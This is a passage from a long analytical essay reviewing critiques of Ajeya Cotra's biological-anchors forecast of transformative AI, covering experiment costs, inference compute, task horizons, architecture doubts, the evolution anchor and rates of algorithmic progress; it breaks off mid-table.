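Hilton and colleagues warned against taking their exponents literally, and thought careful enough measurement might put the true value near 0.5 everywhere. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. It criticizes Hilton's paper and others like it for never checking whether the fitted curves predict new runs. In its own tests, average game scores extrapolated badly, while a rating like the one used in chess extrapolated well. It argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. If that is right, forecasters can't choose any task and calculate the compute it needs from its horizon.

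### Experiments and failed runs

Cotra included experiments in her estimates of spending but not in her estimate of the computing power required. She estimated that in 2020 a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, and she expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became expensive enough for companies to economize on everything else. Her ceiling on spending already allows for these other costs, since she supposed that a rich country might put 1% of its output into a project each year for five years and spend a fifth of the money, or 1% of one year's output, on the final run.

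Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since published their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
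|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out. In the OpenAI figure, experiments also include what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which a company uses to prepare for the final run.

OpenAI's ratio was at the bottom of the range Cotra gave for 2020, and the two smaller companies' ratios were within the range she expected later, but the comparison is loose. Her ratio covers the whole cost of a project, including salaries, while these figures cover only compute, so the full ratios are higher. These figures also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the ratio in FLOP is lower. The OpenAI total is based on press reports of the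 company's projections, which Epoch AI calls quite uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is a guess, and falls to about 12% without the company's video models.

Getting the ratio wrong by a factor of ten would shift Cotra's forecast by only two or three years, because on her trends the gap between the compute required and the compute available halves about every nine months until spending levels off. The choice between her short and long horizons matters far more, since their median compute requirements differ by a factor of about ten million.

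The experiments also affect who can build such a model. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip much of the exploration by reading what the leaders publish or training on their models' output. MiniMax fits this, as Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai, whose ratio is close to OpenAI's, does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If they are right, the price of the final run is closer to the cost of copying a model than to the cost of being first.

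### Compute after pretraining

OpenAI used to increase training compute by around 100 times with each numbered generation of GPT. But in September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year. The likely explanation is post-training. Before OpenAI's o1, developers had used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that amount many times over on a mid-sized model and still use less compute in total than a giant pretraining run would need. Epoch AI expected growth to resume because the training runs had become small relative to OpenAI's available compute.

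Reasoning models also use far more compute when they answer. They may write out thousands of words of working first, or make many attempts and keep the best. Cotra's comparison covers only the training run, so it leaves this compute out. At 2020 prices, a model that does 1e16 FLOP per second would have cost about $360 an hour to run. On her price trend, that falls to about $22 in 2030 and 35 cents in 2045. If the model needs a hundred times as much compute to match an hour of a person's work, that hour of work would cost more than $2,000 in 2030 and about $35 in 2045. The compute used for answering would therefore hardly affect a date in the 2040s, but it could make a model that somebody can afford to train in 2030 too expensive to be worth using.

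Compute used at answer time can also replace some training. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed exchange rates between the two kinds of compute. As one critic reads them, matching the gain from ten thousand times more effective training compute would take a million times more compute at answer time if the gain came entirely from pretraining, but only a hundred times more if it came from reinforcement learning. The critic doubted that this substitution works at such a large scale. He cited the evaluation group METR's tests of GPT-5, which plot success against the number of tokens a model uses. GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, and extra tokens do not seem to help it further, while GPT-5 reaches tasks that take a person more than two hours.

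Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher who then led Cohere's research lab, argued more broadly in a 2024 essay that training FLOP is a poor proxy for what a model can do. Her reasons were that the count leaves out post-training, the compute used to produce answers and the quality of the data, and that small new models keep beating large old ones. For example, Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same compute but got very different exam scores.

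Hooker was writing about laws that single out models by their training compute, and her argument is stronger against those laws than against Cotra's forecast. A legal threshold has to rank models that different companies built with different methods. Cotra's forecast needs only the weaker claim that more compute makes a better model when methods are held fixed, and it uses a separate trend to account for improvements in methods. The forecast would be unreliable if post-training and answer-time compute improve models in ways that this trend cannot account for.

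In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that progress since 2020 has come from compute, through the construction of giant data centres, and that the scaling laws have mostly held. He finds only one break in the trends since Cotra's forecast, a jump in the length of tasks that models could do around 2024, when answer-time compute arrived. He considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. This is a commentator's reading of the charts, not a measurement. It also concerns total compute, whereas Cotra forecast the compute used in the final training run. OpenAI could train GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 while its total computing bill kept rising, and in that case capability tracks the total but not the final run.

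### Task lengths since 2020

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Alexander compares these measurements with Cotra's categories. He writes that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that they are moving through the range of hours and about to reach a day. He concludes that a horizon of seconds is too short for transformative AI and that a horizon of years is probably longer than it requires, since people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. He also cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself.

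Cotra's horizon is how long a model in training waits for feedback, while METR's is how long a job the finished model can do. A one-day horizon on METR's measure therefore doesn't necessarily put a model in Cotra's medium range, which runs from 17 minutes to a week and a half. A model could get all its feedback within minutes and still finish a job that takes a person all day.

That seems to be roughly what has happened. The median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor is 1e31 FLOP, which would cost about $19 trillion in 2026 on her price trend, and nobody has come close to spending even that much. Yet models can now do some tasks that take many hours. This is better evidence for Shah's argument than his own calculation was, because models gained skill on long tasks without anything close to a long-horizon budget. Better algorithms since 2020 explain part of the difference. METR's tasks also have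 clear goals and checkable results, which makes them easier to train for than most work in the economy.

The measurements also have limits. In a note METR (2026) published in January, one of the time-horizon work's main authors argued that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. He also corrected a common misreading: the time horizon measures how much continuous human labour an AI can replace, not how long it can work on its own. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months before he wrote. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The one-day horizon that Alexander says models are about to reach is therefore already longer than METR can measure well, and the horizons of weeks and months that the AI Futures team has in mind are far longer still.

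### What the forecasters knew in 2020

Cotra had already named the horizon as her biggest uncertainty. In July 2020 she proposed improving a code-writing model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether its code runs, whether it passes tests that the model might partly write itself, and what human reviewers think of it. That is close to how companies now train models to program. She also guessed that models with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work people do. But neither she nor practitioners in 2020 had a measurement of how far training on short tasks carries over to long ones.

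Practitioners who discussed the horizon mostly tried to improve Cotra's estimate. Shah gave more weight to shorter horizons but kept her framework. Hilton and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to its implications for her forecast, and thanked Cotra and Paul Christiano for their help. Hooker's objection would rule out compute as the unit of measurement. The field is divided on that point, since the companies that train the largest models keep buying more compute.

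Later evidence has contradicted Cotra most on answer-time compute, which she left out and which became important with o1, four years after her draft. Her range for experiments has held up reasonably well. Results so far support the low end of her estimates for the horizon, at least for software, where a test can score a model's work within minutes.

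## Whether today's architectures are enough

The disputes over data, horizons and experiments are about what a training run would require, on the assumption that the run would succeed. Success depends partly on the network's architecture, meaning which parts connect to which and what arithmetic each part does. Cotra assumed that, with enough compute and as much data as they wanted, researchers could probably have used the architectures and algorithms of 2020 to train a transformative model within a few years of trying. She wrote that her forecasting model would not be useful to anyone who gave this a small probability.

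### Evolution as the fallback

Cotra's evolution anchor is the main argument that some affordable amount of compute must be enough. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer. If every better method failed, researchers could in principle rerun the process by simulating creatures with nervous systems, letting them compete, and breeding from the winners. Human-made designs and training methods should be at least as efficient as evolution, so the computation it performed, which Cotra put at 1e41 FLOP, is a soft upper limit on what researchers would need.

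In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method. He still finds it useful because he uses the anchors to set limits on AI timelines rather than to estimate them precisely.

The evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP is hard to take seriously as an estimate. At 1e4 FLOP per second for each worm-sized brain, the ancestral population performs 1e25 FLOP every second. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, point out that GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. That equals about two seconds of the ancestral population's computation. The anchor can still serve as an upper limit, since a limit can be far above the true value.

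The limit also has little bearing on dates before the end of the century. At the end of Cotra's hardware trend, a dollar buys about 1e23 FLOP, so a trillion dollars buys 1e35, which is a million times too little. Better algorithms would have to make up the difference. Cotra uses the anchor mainly to support her judgement that there is a 90% probability that evolution's computation would be enough. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because he thought evolutionary algorithms were an inefficient way to train anything.

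### Lin's two doubts

Jennifer Lin, who writes about the theory of neural networks, reviewed the draft in April 2022, and her review won a prize in a contest for criticism of the effective altruism movement. She doubted that the architectures of the time would scale to general intelligence, and that the evolution argument could support the forecast if they didn't.

Cotra's draft gives the universal approximation theorem as one reason for optimism. The theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Lin replied that the theorem only shows that suitable parameters exist and gives no reason to think training will find them.

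Lin gave the example of a simple network that learns to add numbers of up to n digits, with separate inputs and outputs for each digit. The parameters for digit n+1 never receive a useful correction, because no training example uses that position. Training therefore doesn't teach the network to add longer numbers, even though it has the capacity to. She linked this to a theory of such networks by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin. On her reading, training them amounts to fitting a linear model to an enormous set of features, which is powerful but rules out some kinds of computation, such as anything that needs memory.

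A commenter objected that Lin had analysed only feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, while language models use other designs. Lin agreed that she had not shown those designs would fail, and said she had meant to illustrate how somebody might prove such a limit.

The addition example largely held for transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuned transformers did badly on problems longer than those in their training data, and that making the model bigger didn't help. A pretrained model did much better when the researchers showed it some worked examples and had it write out its steps before answering. So Lin was right that size alone would not fix the fault, but the improvement came from a new way of using the same architecture.

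Her other doubt concerned the search. To rerun evolution, researchers would need a simulated world, a way to connect brains to it through bodies and senses, and a space of possible brain designs to search. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect the world to be an obstacle. The space of designs worried her more. She thought that evolution had explored a far wider range of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that nobody could say how to define that range. Brains have tangled wiring that carries signals backwards as well as forwards and changes during life. Their rules for updating from one moment to the next also look more complicated than those of a neural network.

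This makes it hard to choose what to search. A small space built around the networks of 2020 may not contain a general intelligence, while one broad enough to include the human brain may be too large to search. The compute needed for a brute-force search grows quickly with the number of design choices. Suppose that training GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP and that a run of that size is enough to test one design. Evolution's 1e41 FLOP would then be enough for about 3e17 tests, which would cover every combination of 58 yes-or-no choices. Covering 100 such choices would take about 4e53 FLOP.

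Researchers would not search that blindly. A commenter similarly argued that researchers copying evolution would skip its uneventful stretches and set challenges that reward intelligence. But any shortcut depends on knowing which designs and challenges matter, and Lin argued that nobody knows this. She thought the breakthroughs needed for a paradigm more efficient than deep learning might take well over 30 years.

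### What the simulated world would cost

Cotra assumed that nearly all the compute in a simulation of evolution would go to the animals' brains and very little to their environment. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that nobody had established this. If the environment is as complex as the animals in it, then her estimate of 1e41 FLOP is not an upper limit. He was most concerned about people using the estimate to persuade sceptics that AI would probably arrive this century.

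Kokotajlo answered with a rough calculation. If simulating the brains takes 1e25 FLOP for each simulated second, using another 4e24 to simulate the world doesn't change the total much. Earth's surface is 5e14 square metres, so each 10-metre square gets about 1e12 FLOP per second, roughly the output of a good graphics card. He thought that was probably enough. The answer changes if every creature needs its own detailed surroundings, since the same 4e24 FLOP gives each worm only a few thousand FLOP per second.

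Ahuja and Schmidt collected other estimates, which differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude.

| What somebody simulates or counts | FLOP over a billion years | Compared with 1e41 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the game Minecraft | 5e27 | negligible |
| One model of the Earth's atmosphere | 4e29 | negligible |
| Everything the Earth's energy budget could have computed | 1e45 | 10,000 times |
| A modest graphics card for every worm | 1e48 | 10 million times |
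| Every relevant atom, at 1 FLOP per second each | 1e60 | 1e19 times |

Sempere suggested the game and the atmosphere as reference points. Both figures describe a single machine left running, and a planet of interacting creatures could not share one machine. The worm figure follows from Kokotajlo's reasoning. The atom count comes from a blogger who multiplied ten billion people by 1e28 atoms each, then by a million to account for all other life. Ahuja and Schmidt call that million arbitrary and think 1 FLOP per atom is far too low.

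Ege Erdil, a forecaster, based his estimate on energy rather than simulation. He divided the energy the Earth receives in a year, about 4e24 joules, by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, which gives 1e47 erasures a year. He then reduced the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude, to 1e36 FLOP a year, because an operation uses many bits, real systems are far from the physical limit, most sunlight does nothing for evolution, and the Earth is much warmer than he had first assumed. Ahuja and Schmidt redid the calculation with the energy efficiency of a human brain and of a human body, and got upper limits of 6e40 and 2e40, slightly below Cotra's figure. They note that this approach still leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world, which may take more energy than the real events did.

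Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate evolution's environment, but gave up after about 20 hours. They could not find a principled way to decide how detailed the simulated world must be, or how much of the Earth and its history to include. Once they began guessing at what evolution could have done without, their estimate no longer rested on what evolution did, which had been the anchor's appeal. They posted the work as an unpolished draft, so their figures illustrate the disagreement but are not an established result.

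The argument also doesn't account for luck. People can only observe a planet on which intelligence evolved, so the Earth's history doesn't show how often evolution produces it. Erdil put the correction for this at up to six orders of magnitude. It could be zero if the abilities that matter appeared within the last ten million years, because the model he used would put the last improbable step about 300 million years ago.

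A literal rerun of evolution would also take too long. It covers 1e16 seconds, so even at a thousand times normal speed it would last about 300,000 years. Kokotajlo accepted that clock time would be a good objection for anyone who put real weight on the rerun. He had used the anchor only as a loose limit and was surprised to learn that others placed probability on it. An error of six orders of magnitude would lower the probability in Cotra's forecast by at most ten percentage points for 2100, and by almost nothing for 2050.

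### The genome anchor and how brains learn

The genome anchor, whose model is only as large as the human genome, needs far less compute. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, objected that Cotra's choice of this size would make sense only if people learned nothing during their lives. An adult's abilities come from both the genome and decades of experience, which the brain stores in its synapses.

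| In biology | In Cotra's genome anchor | In Byrnes's version |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | the model's parameters | the architecture and the settings of the training method |
| One human lifetime | one training example | a whole training run |
| Adult synapses | the model's working state as it runs | the model's parameters |

On Byrnes's version, researchers need only enough lifetime-sized training runs to find good settings. He guessed 10 to 100, though he said he had no particular basis for the guess. He argued that the number would be small because laboratories run small studies, diagnose the results, and extrapolate, rather than trying every setting at full scale. He believed that OpenAI had trained the largest GPT-3 only once. Another commenter calculated that 10 to 100 runs would put the requirement one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor, and the median date at about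 2035. Hobbhahn also distrusted the genome anchor and gave it 1%, compared with Cotra's 10%.

Byrnes's comparison raises a wider objection, that brains and neural networks run different kinds of algorithm. A brain keeps learning throughout its life. Developers train a language model on an enormous number of very short examples and then freeze its parameters, so it learns little from the work it does afterwards. Byrnes admitted that his analogy is imperfect for this reason. The difference alone doesn't show that a brain-sized network would be inadequate, but it weakens any argument that matching the brain's compute must be enough.

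### Fifty, ten or five per cent

When Lin posted her review for discussion, Kokotajlo traced their disagreement to how likely it is that the brain has some special architecture outside the space of current algorithms, which researchers imitating evolution would miss by making the search space too small to include it or too large to search. He wrote that this felt about 50% likely to Lin and 10% likely to Cotra, and that he thought even 5% was generous given the history of AI. He asked Lin whether she agreed that their remaining disagreement came from different intuitions and priors.

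Lin agreed that as long as the amount of "special sauce" is a free parameter, uncertainty about it may dominate the question of dates, and people who think it is large may ignore the rest of the calculation. Kokotajlo accepted that too. The effect appears when the three probabilities replace Cotra's 10% weight on the case where no anchor is enough, with her other weights kept in proportion.

| Probability that no anchor is enough | Transformative AI by 2052 | By 2100 |
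|---|---|---|
| 5% (Kokotajlo) | 53% | about 83% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 50% | almost 80% |
| 50% (Lin) | 28% | about 44% |

Kokotajlo and Cotra barely differ here, but with Lin's number the forecast gives transformative AI less than a 50% chance of arriving this century. The table is somewhat unfair to Lin, because Cotra's last category means no transformative AI before 2100, and Lin acknowledged that someone might discover a better paradigm before then.

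### Machines that search for designs

Lin's doubt about search can be partly tested, because researchers have had computers look for network designs since well before her review. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google made the method famous in 2016 by having one network propose designs for others. Their search ran on 800 graphics processors for 28 days to find a good image classifier. Later methods needed less computation because they trained one large network containing all the candidate designs, which shared parameters.

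In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared automated methods for designing neural networks with random search on a standard language task and a standard image task. Random search with early stopping, which drops weak candidates partway through training, did at least as well as ENAS, one of the leading methods. When the random candidates shared parameters, the result was among the best published on the language task and highly competitive on the image task. Li and Talwalkar also found that many papers in the field came without enough material to reproduce their results.

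Random search does well when most of the options are good, and people had already filled these search spaces with parts that work. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried a much wider space in AutoML-Zero, evolving whole learning programs out of basic mathematical operations. Even for very simple tasks, a good program could be as rare as one in a trillion. Evolution still found small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, the standard training method. That is a success for blind search, but the idea it recovered was decades old and the problems were toy ones. The two results fit Lin's account of the difficulty well, since search was easy when people had already done the hard part but otherwise took a great deal of computing.

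Language models have since begun to guide the search. In 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions go into the next round. It found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up one component of the software that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by about 1%. That year Yixiu Liu and colleagues reported that a group of AI agents had run 1,773 experiments on a family of transformer variants and found 106 designs that beat earlier ones, all tested on small models.

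These systems need a quick, reliable score for each candidate. Matrix multiplication has one, but a design for general intelligence may not, because its advantage might appear only in a very large and expensive run. Open-ended research is also still hard for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original papers rejected both results.

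### LeCun, Chollet and Sutton

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path." One of his arguments is that young children take in far more data than these models do. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry some 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 1e15 bytes, about fifty times the text used to train a large language model. The usual reply is that children born blind also learn to reason, so the volume of visual data can't be what matters most.

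LeCun instead proposes a model that learns from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of what is missing, rather than the next word. Meta's first published version for images, I-JEPA, is built from transformers, so he mainly objects to what models learn from and what they try to predict. Cotra never assumed that a transformative model would be a language model, so someone could accept all of LeCun's criticisms of language models and still use her forecast.

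François Chollet, who created the widely used software library Keras, wanted to stop developers from getting high scores by using more data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. In his test, ARC, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Each rule is supposed to be new to the test-taker, so memorized answers don't help.

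For years the results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored only 5% in 2024. But in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. The ARC Prize Foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* lists a score of 97.5% for that model on the original test by July 2026.

The foundation's third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in small games without instructions. The best score at its release in March 2026 was about half a percent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs alone would not pass his test, but the early scores did not mean that the underlying architecture was a dead end.

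Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the practitioner people most often cite in favour of compute. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods which exploit growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that vision had succeeded partly because people designed convolutional networks, whose structure lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. But Sutton himself called language models a dead end in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that they learn by imitating people and not from the consequences of their own actions.

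### Technical knowledge and prior belief

Some of these objections required technical knowledge. Lin's correction about the approximation theorem, which a generalist might miss, removed one of Cotra's reasons for optimism. The objection that simulating a world takes compute required no experience of training models, and a forecaster argued it most forcefully. Ahuja and Schmidt wrote that they lacked the expertise to quantify the search space problem, and Lin, who understood it better, didn't quantify it either.

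Practitioners disagree about whether language models are a route to general intelligence. LeCun and Sutton, for different reasons, say they are not, while the companies that build the models keep making them larger. But LeCun and Sutton want neural networks that learn from much more experience, and neither says that compute is irrelevant. They disagree with those companies about the training method, which Cotra's forecast leaves open.

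Later evidence has so far favoured Cotra over Lin. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has arrived, and that progress has continued without one. The transformer dates from 2017, and changes in training and use have repeatedly overcome what looked like limits of the design. This evidence narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. If everyone agreed that the progress since 2020 was twice as likely in a world where current architectures are enough as in one where they aren't, Lin's probability that they aren't would fall from 50% to 33%, Cotra's from 10% to about 5%, and Kokotajlo's from 5% to under 3%. Lin would still be more than ten times as doubtful as Kokotajlo, because they started so far apart.

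## How fast algorithms improve

Even without a new paradigm, researchers keep finding ways to train the networks they already have with less compute. Cotra's forecast represents all of that work with a single rate of algorithmic progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. This was the least accurate of the trends she projected, and the error made her date too late.

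### Retraining AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 started the current wave of deep learning. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly open-source copies with the recommended settings, and counted the compute each had used by the time it matched that score. They calculated this by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the collection and the number of passes.

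Cotra started from the 44-fold reduction in computation that EfficientNet, from 2019, achieved compared with AlexNet. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes and half as much arithmetic on each pass. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip density doubles every two years, gives about an 11-fold improvement over the seven years between the two models.

The figure depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rates fall more smoothly during training, which often improved their measured efficiency by two to four times.

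They collected figures for other tasks as well.

| Task | Period | Saving in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, AlexNet's score | 2012 to 2019 | 44-fold | 16 months |
| Image recognition, the higher score of ResNet | 4 years | 10-fold | 17 months |
| Translation | 3 years | 61-fold | 6 months |
| Go | 1 year | 8-fold | 4 months |
| Dota | 2 months | 5-fold | 25 days |

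The Go and Dota results come from single teams improving their own systems over a short time, so they are weak evidence about a whole field. Translation is a better comparison, and efficiency there improved almost three times as fast as in image recognition.

Hernandez and Brown then estimated the growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they had measured a 25-fold saving from better algorithms by 2018. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 7.5 million-fold.

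They thought a factor of 25 was probably too low, because their method can measure savings only after some network has reached the score. AlexNet did something no earlier system could do, and matching it by enlarging older systems would have taken far more compute than AlexNet used. They argued that first-time gains like this might be worth a factor of 100 or more.

### Cotra's adjustment

Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time to two to three years. Many teams compete on a simple task like image classification, but nobody has trained a transformative model, so teams can't work directly on reducing the computing power needed to train one. Improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also have to combine vision, language and movement, and an improvement in one might not help the others. Her other evidence was a 2013 study by the researcher Katja Grace, which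 covered six fields, including chess and Go. Cotra did not examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She also capped the total reduction in compute requirements from better algorithms at between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Raising the rate of improvement without raising the cap makes the forecast reach the cap sooner, after which it includes no further algorithmic progress. If requirements halve every two and a half years, algorithms take about 8 years to save one order of magnitude and 42 years to save five. If requirements fall threefold every year, the same savings take about 2 years and 10 years.

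In a passage of the draft that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra wrote that of her four main inputs she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She expected many readers to want a different number, and thought some would want one that implied faster progress.

### Who objected to the rate

The blogger nostalgebraist quoted that passage in his own criticism of the draft. His main complaint was about Moore's law, and he mentioned algorithms almost as an aside, saying that the forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers. That point required careful reading but not experience training models.

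In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argued that transformers were improving faster than image classifiers. He estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5. He thought she had also left out the compilers and programming libraries that make AI chips faster, and the help that AI gives to AI researchers. His best-guess median was 2036, sixteen years before hers. Algorithms account for only part of that difference, since he also lowered the compute requirement and gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors.

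A reader of Cotra's 2022 update had heard that newer data implied a halving time of one year, and asked whether she still believed in two and a half. Cotra shortened her timeline in that update, but a commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that none of her roughly five reasons was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

Hobbhahn's faster rate made the date earlier, and so would the one-year halving time that Cotra's reader had heard of. The remark by nostalgebraist was a reason to trust the forecast less, but it didn't favour an earlier or a later date. People who complain that compute forecasts neglect algorithms often expect a later date. Jennifer Lin and Gary Marcus, for example, expected one because they thought researchers still lacked an essential idea. Cotra did neglect algorithms, by her own account, but correcting for this makes her date years earlier.

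### What the correction does to the date

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs behind Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data and projections. Scott Alexander reports the results in Astral Codex Ten. The forecasters had effective compute growing 3.6 times a year, whereas Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and on the price of compute, though they ignored the growing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 1.3 times more efficient each year. Epoch AI's figure was 3. (Epoch AI also has physical compute alone growing 3.6 times a year, which is easy to confuse with the forecasters' total.)

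Alexander describes the distance to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude annually and covers that distance in about 22 years. The same calculation gives the number of years each correction adds or removes.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover the distance |
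|---|---|---|
| The forecasters' own | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the forecasters' inputs give a date of about 2042, and the corrected inputs give about 2032. Crox reran Davidson's full model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030, compared with Davidson's median of 2043.

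The division is crude because it uses one distance, where Cotra spread her probability over 22 orders of magnitude, and because it holds growth constant, although she expected spending to slow. Once spending reaches her $1 billion mark in 2025, the trends in her central case combine to give growth of only about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate the distance takes 31 years. In the bottom row, physical compute has to grow three-million-fold in under twelve years, and someone would have to fund that growth. Algorithms supply another 5.6 orders of magnitude, more than Cotra's highest cap allowed. The table shows how strongly the date depends on the growth rate and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

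Alexander blames the choice of task for the error. He argues that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Hernandez and Brown had looked for this effect within image recognition and found almost no difference, with halving times of 16 and 17 months at two levels of difficulty. In their data, the rate of progress depended more on the kind of task than on the target score.

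A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, offered a rival explanation, which Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He thought Cotra's mistake was her starting estimate, that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a graphics card. Most of them had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have produced much the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. But algorithms improve, so the estimate can't be right in all three years. Twenty years of progress amounts to 2.4 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate, and 9.5 if algorithms improve threefold each year.

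Both this explanation and Alexander's could be correct, but an error in the starting point affects the forecast less than an error in the rate, unless the starting point is very wrong. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, removing the whole 2.5 orders of magnitude brings the date forward by four and a half years.

### Measuring progress in language models

Epoch AI's threefold rate matches a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Most later estimates of the rate are higher.

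Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of performance. They gathered 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single scale of ability to them, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related ability to training compute:

Ability = k × log(compute) + b

The constant k measures how much ability a model gains from more compute, and b measures how good its algorithms and data are. Algorithmic progress is the rise in b over time. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b among the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),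 or about 6.

The result is very sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

In 2025, Aaron Scher and his team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, estimated a narrower measure called catch-up progress. This is how fast the compute needed for a given score falls after a model first reaches that score. Their median estimate was a 16-fold reduction per year.

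| What researchers measured or assumed | Saving in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | about 1.3 times | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | |
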